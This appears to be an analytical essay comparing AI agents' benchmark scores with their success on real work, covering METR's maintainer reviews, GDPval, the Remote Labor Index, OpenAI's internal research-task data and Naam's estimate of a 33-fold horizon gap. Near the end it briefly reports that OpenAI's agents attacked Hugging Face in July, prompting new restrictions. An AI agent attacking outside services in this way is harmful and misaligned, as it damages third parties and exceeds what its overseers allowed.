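A program's maintainers want a change to work, but they also want readable code that fits the rest of the project, with documentation and new tests. In 2025, METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a set of 18 tasks from the projects in its first trial. The agent's code passed the developers' own tests 38 percent of the time, but none of it was ready to use. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix each passing solution.

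A METR note from March 2026 applied the same idea to SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 programming problems. Four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written changes to three of the benchmark's projects. They would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the automatic tests, even after METR adjusted for how often maintainers reject human-written changes. At that rate, a model that scored 80 percent on such a project would have solved about 40 percent of the problems acceptably.

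This probably exaggerates the difference between AI and human programmers, because the agents had only one attempt, while a human contributor would read the maintainers' comments and try again. Forecasts depend on whether the acceptable share stays the same. If it stays at half, acceptable work grows at the same percentage rate as the score. METR found some evidence that acceptance was improving more slowly than test scores, but not enough to be confident.

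### Benchmarks built from paid work

In some benchmarks, people rather than automatic checks judge the kind of work that customers pay for. OpenAI's GDPval covers 44 occupations. Experts compare an AI's document, spreadsheet or presentation with a professional's, without knowing which is which. The Remote Labor Index, from the data company Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, measures the share of 240 freelance projects for which a reasonable client would accept the AI's work.

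The two tests gave very different results within weeks of each other in autumn 2025. On GDPval, experts judged the best model's work to be as good as the professional's or better in 47.6 percent of cases. On the Remote Labor Index, the best agent completed six of the 240 projects acceptably, or 2.5 percent. By March 2026, OpenAI was reporting 83 percent on GDPval for its GPT-5.4. The Remote Labor Index result comes from agents that are now a year old, so it is weak evidence of what today's agents could do.

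Much of the contrast comes from the tasks. GDPval supplies the request and the necessary files, and usually asks for one document. The freelance projects include video, architecture and three-dimensional design, which take longer and require good vision. Both tests use real paid work, so a forecaster can't tell from that alone how well a score will carry over to other jobs. Agents still score low on some professional work. Dunham (2026) reports in *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds* that agents rarely met professional standards on a new Scale AI benchmark.

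Pay is also a poor guide to difficulty for AI. METR's note on limitations mentions that on SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, a job's price didn't correlate with how often models completed it. Price should roughly reflect the hours a programmer needs, so METR would have expected models to fail more often on expensive jobs. METR says it still doesn't know why they didn't.

### Research tasks inside OpenAI

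Records of the tasks employees give to AI reflect ordinary work more closely than any benchmark does. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that in October agents completed 46 percent of its researchers' two-to-four-hour tasks without help, twice the share in March, and 35 percent of the four-to-eight-hour tasks. The task lengths are estimates of how long a person would need.

AI also did much of the judging. In its earlier report, from September, OpenAI explained that an AI agent had classified each task as a success or failure. The company left out tasks whose outcome it couldn't establish. Suppose agents clearly succeed at 40 tasks out of 100, clearly fail at 30, and leave 30 uncertain. The reported rate would be 57 percent, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40 to 70 percent. OpenAI updated its method for the November figures, so the two reports don't form a single series.

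Part of the improvement may come from how researchers use the agents. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that people may have changed what they delegate. If they learned which tasks suit an agent, success rates would rise even with the same model. If they gave better models harder tasks of the same length, success rates would understate the models' progress.

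From August to October, success varied widely between kinds of work. The figures in the table come from OpenAI, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) and TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. Some categories are broader than others and may overlap.

| Kind of work | Success without human help |
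|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Creating environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code to run and serve models | 25% |

The lowest rate is for code, which a computer can usually test, so ease of checking doesn't fully explain where agents do well. Code that serves models to millions of users is part of a large private system that an agent's changes have to fit. The tasks with the highest rates may also be shorter.

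### Tasks that require judgement

In METR's update of 20 November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues tested some of the skills that automatic scoring leaves out, using tasks relevant to AI research in which success depends on judgement. Newsroom America describes two of these tasks. In one, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

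Models are nevertheless improving at designing tests. A year earlier, METR rated their work "clearly below the bar", while newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reach "borderline above the bar". That bar must be lower than actual usefulness, since METR used none of the designs. We can't calculate a rate of growth from the two verbal ratings because we don't know how far apart they are. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. Each result takes up experts' time, and experts can disagree about what makes a design good.

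A separate experiment gave agents a whole research problem. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* explains that its researchers took the main questions from two unpublished papers and gave agents thousands of dollars' worth of computing to answer them. In their paper on the experiment, Kirgis and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the unpublished papers rejected both results. Two questions are a tiny sample, and newer models have appeared since.

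Even when a score is automatic and fully verifiable, agents can struggle once the easy improvements are gone. Volunteers in the NanoGPT speedrun compete to train a small language model as fast as possible, and have cut the time from 45 minutes to less than two. METR let six models try to improve on a record from March 2026, with up to $10,000 per run. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, the two best models made training only about 1 and 1.5 percent faster. METR estimates, very roughly, that people spend about $2,500 on each 1 percent improvement. Most of the human effort had gone into ideas that didn't work, and a list of records doesn't show how much of that effort the next one will need.

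### Naam's 33-fold gap

In November 2026, Naam compared time horizons inferred from benchmarks with horizons based on OpenAI's and Google's own data. To get the benchmark-based horizons, he converted the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) scores of the models the companies were using into METR-style horizons at 80 percent success. He found that these were 33 times as long as the horizon based on company data at OpenAI and 41 times as long at Google. He also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80 percent horizon grew slowly from June to October.

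He also compares the companies' figures with the best model available on 1 September. Its 80 percent horizon after the conversion is 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. This implies that the companies' own horizons are about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. A logistic curve through OpenAI's two success rates for October reaches 80 percent at about 16 minutes, which is reasonably close to the implied 12.

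Converting ECI scores into time horizons does seem to work at 50 percent success, though one objection Naam lists is that the ECI may not be the ideal measure. If we start from GPT-5's score of 150 and add 14 points a year, the frontier reaches about 165 in September 2026. Ho and colleagues' formula converts that score into a horizon of about 31 hours, and METR measured about 40 hours for GPT-6 Astra. The 80 percent horizon is usually about a fifth as long as the 50 percent horizon, so Astra's should be roughly 8 hours.

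This supports the 33-fold ratio more than the 133-fold one. Multiplying 12 minutes by 33 gives 6.6 hours, which is close to 8, while the 133-fold ratio gives 26.7 hours, more than three times too long. The source horizons are also uncertain. METR (2026) warns that results become more sensitive to the choice of analysis as its tasks run out, but an error of this kind could hardly remove a 33-fold gap.

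The two datasets may measure task length differently. METR times skilled people who are new to a project, and on METR's own software these people took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. If OpenAI's estimates describe how long its own researchers would need, this difference alone could explain much of the gap. The gap would still matter to OpenAI, which has to compare agents with the researchers it employs.

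The definition of success also differs. OpenAI's November figures count only tasks that agents completed without help, even though real requests often leave out information. The September report found that, over six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. If that was still true in October, agents completed at least 70 percent of these tasks when people could step in, compared with 35 percent on their own.

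Naam also lists the objection that some tasks are impossible. A researcher may ask for an experiment that can't work, or abandon the request halfway. If a fifth of the tasks in OpenAI's data were impossible, the 80 percent horizon on the others would be about 44 minutes instead of 16. That would reduce the 33-fold gap to about 12-fold.

**The 80 percent threshold.** OpenAI's published rates are all below 50 percent for tasks of two hours or more, so we have to extend the curve a long way to estimate where it reaches 80. The next table does this for both months:

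| | March | October | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 50 min | 2 h 10 min | 2.6 times |
| 80% horizon | 13 min | 16 min | 1.3 times |

The same data show rapid growth at one threshold and almost none at the other, because success rose most on the longer tasks, which flattened the curve. The 80 percent figure is also very sensitive to results on long tasks. If agents had completed 30 percent of the four-to-eight-hour tasks in October instead of 35, the calculated 80 percent horizon would have been 36 minutes, more than twice as long despite the worse results. Success rates on shorter tasks would give a better estimate. A manager who wants to delegate without checking needs a high threshold, but two data points are too few to show that the horizon has stalled.

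Naam's evidence of a widening gap covers only June to October, and those months were unusual. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, after which the company shut down a service it used for training and restored it with significant new restrictions. In August it limited where researchers could run Astra. Agents may have failed more often because of these restrictions, or because researchers changed which tasks they delegated to them.

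The remaining objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead. Anthropic says that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August, but The Rundown AI notes that this figure isn't comparable with OpenAI's success rates. Anthropic counts Claude as leading when it completes most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. Naam replies that Anthropic hasn't published data as detailed as OpenAI's and calls on it to do so. A 33-fold difference would amount to five doublings, or more than a year's lead even at METR's fastest rates. That seems unlikely, since OpenAI's and Anthropic's models do about equally well on public tests.

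### A gap in level and a gap in growth

If agents' horizon on real work is always a fixed fraction of their horizon on METR's tasks, a forecaster only has to move the dates back. If the fraction is shrinking, the benchmark trend is the wrong one to extend. The next table calculates when each horizon would reach a working month of 167 hours at 50 percent success. It uses METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months and the five months calculated from OpenAI's data:

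| Horizon | Start, autumn 2026 | Doubling time | Time to a working month |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's tasks | 40 h | 3.6 months | 7 months |
| OpenAI's tasks, if only the level differs | 2 h 10 min | 3.6 months | 23 months |
| OpenAI's tasks, if growth is also slower | 2 h 10 min | 5 months | 31 months |

The difference in level delays the date by 16 months, and slower growth adds another eight. Slower growth would also raise the ratio between the two horizons from 18 today to about 66 after two years. Extending the 80 percent figures from March and October instead would give a wait of nearly 15 years.

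The evidence is strong that AI performs worse on work outside the tests than on benchmarks. Maintainers reject code that passes its tests, and agents complete fewer than half of OpenAI's two-to-four-hour tasks, although Astra can do week-long tasks in METR's suite. The evidence that performance outside the tests is also improving more slowly is much weaker. OpenAI's own version of the ECI has been rising by 16.4 points a year, or about 9.6 points from March to October. At 5 points per doubling, this would predict 1.9 doublings of the time horizon. The 50 percent horizon on OpenAI's research tasks doubled about 1.4 times, but changes in what researchers delegated could account for the difference or could have made it look smaller than it is.

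OpenAI could save a sample of real requests, with the files as they were at the time, and give the same sample to each new model. People would have to judge the results by the same standard each time. The sample would become a benchmark, with the usual risk that models eventually train on it, but for a year or two it could show whether models improve as fast on real work as on tests.
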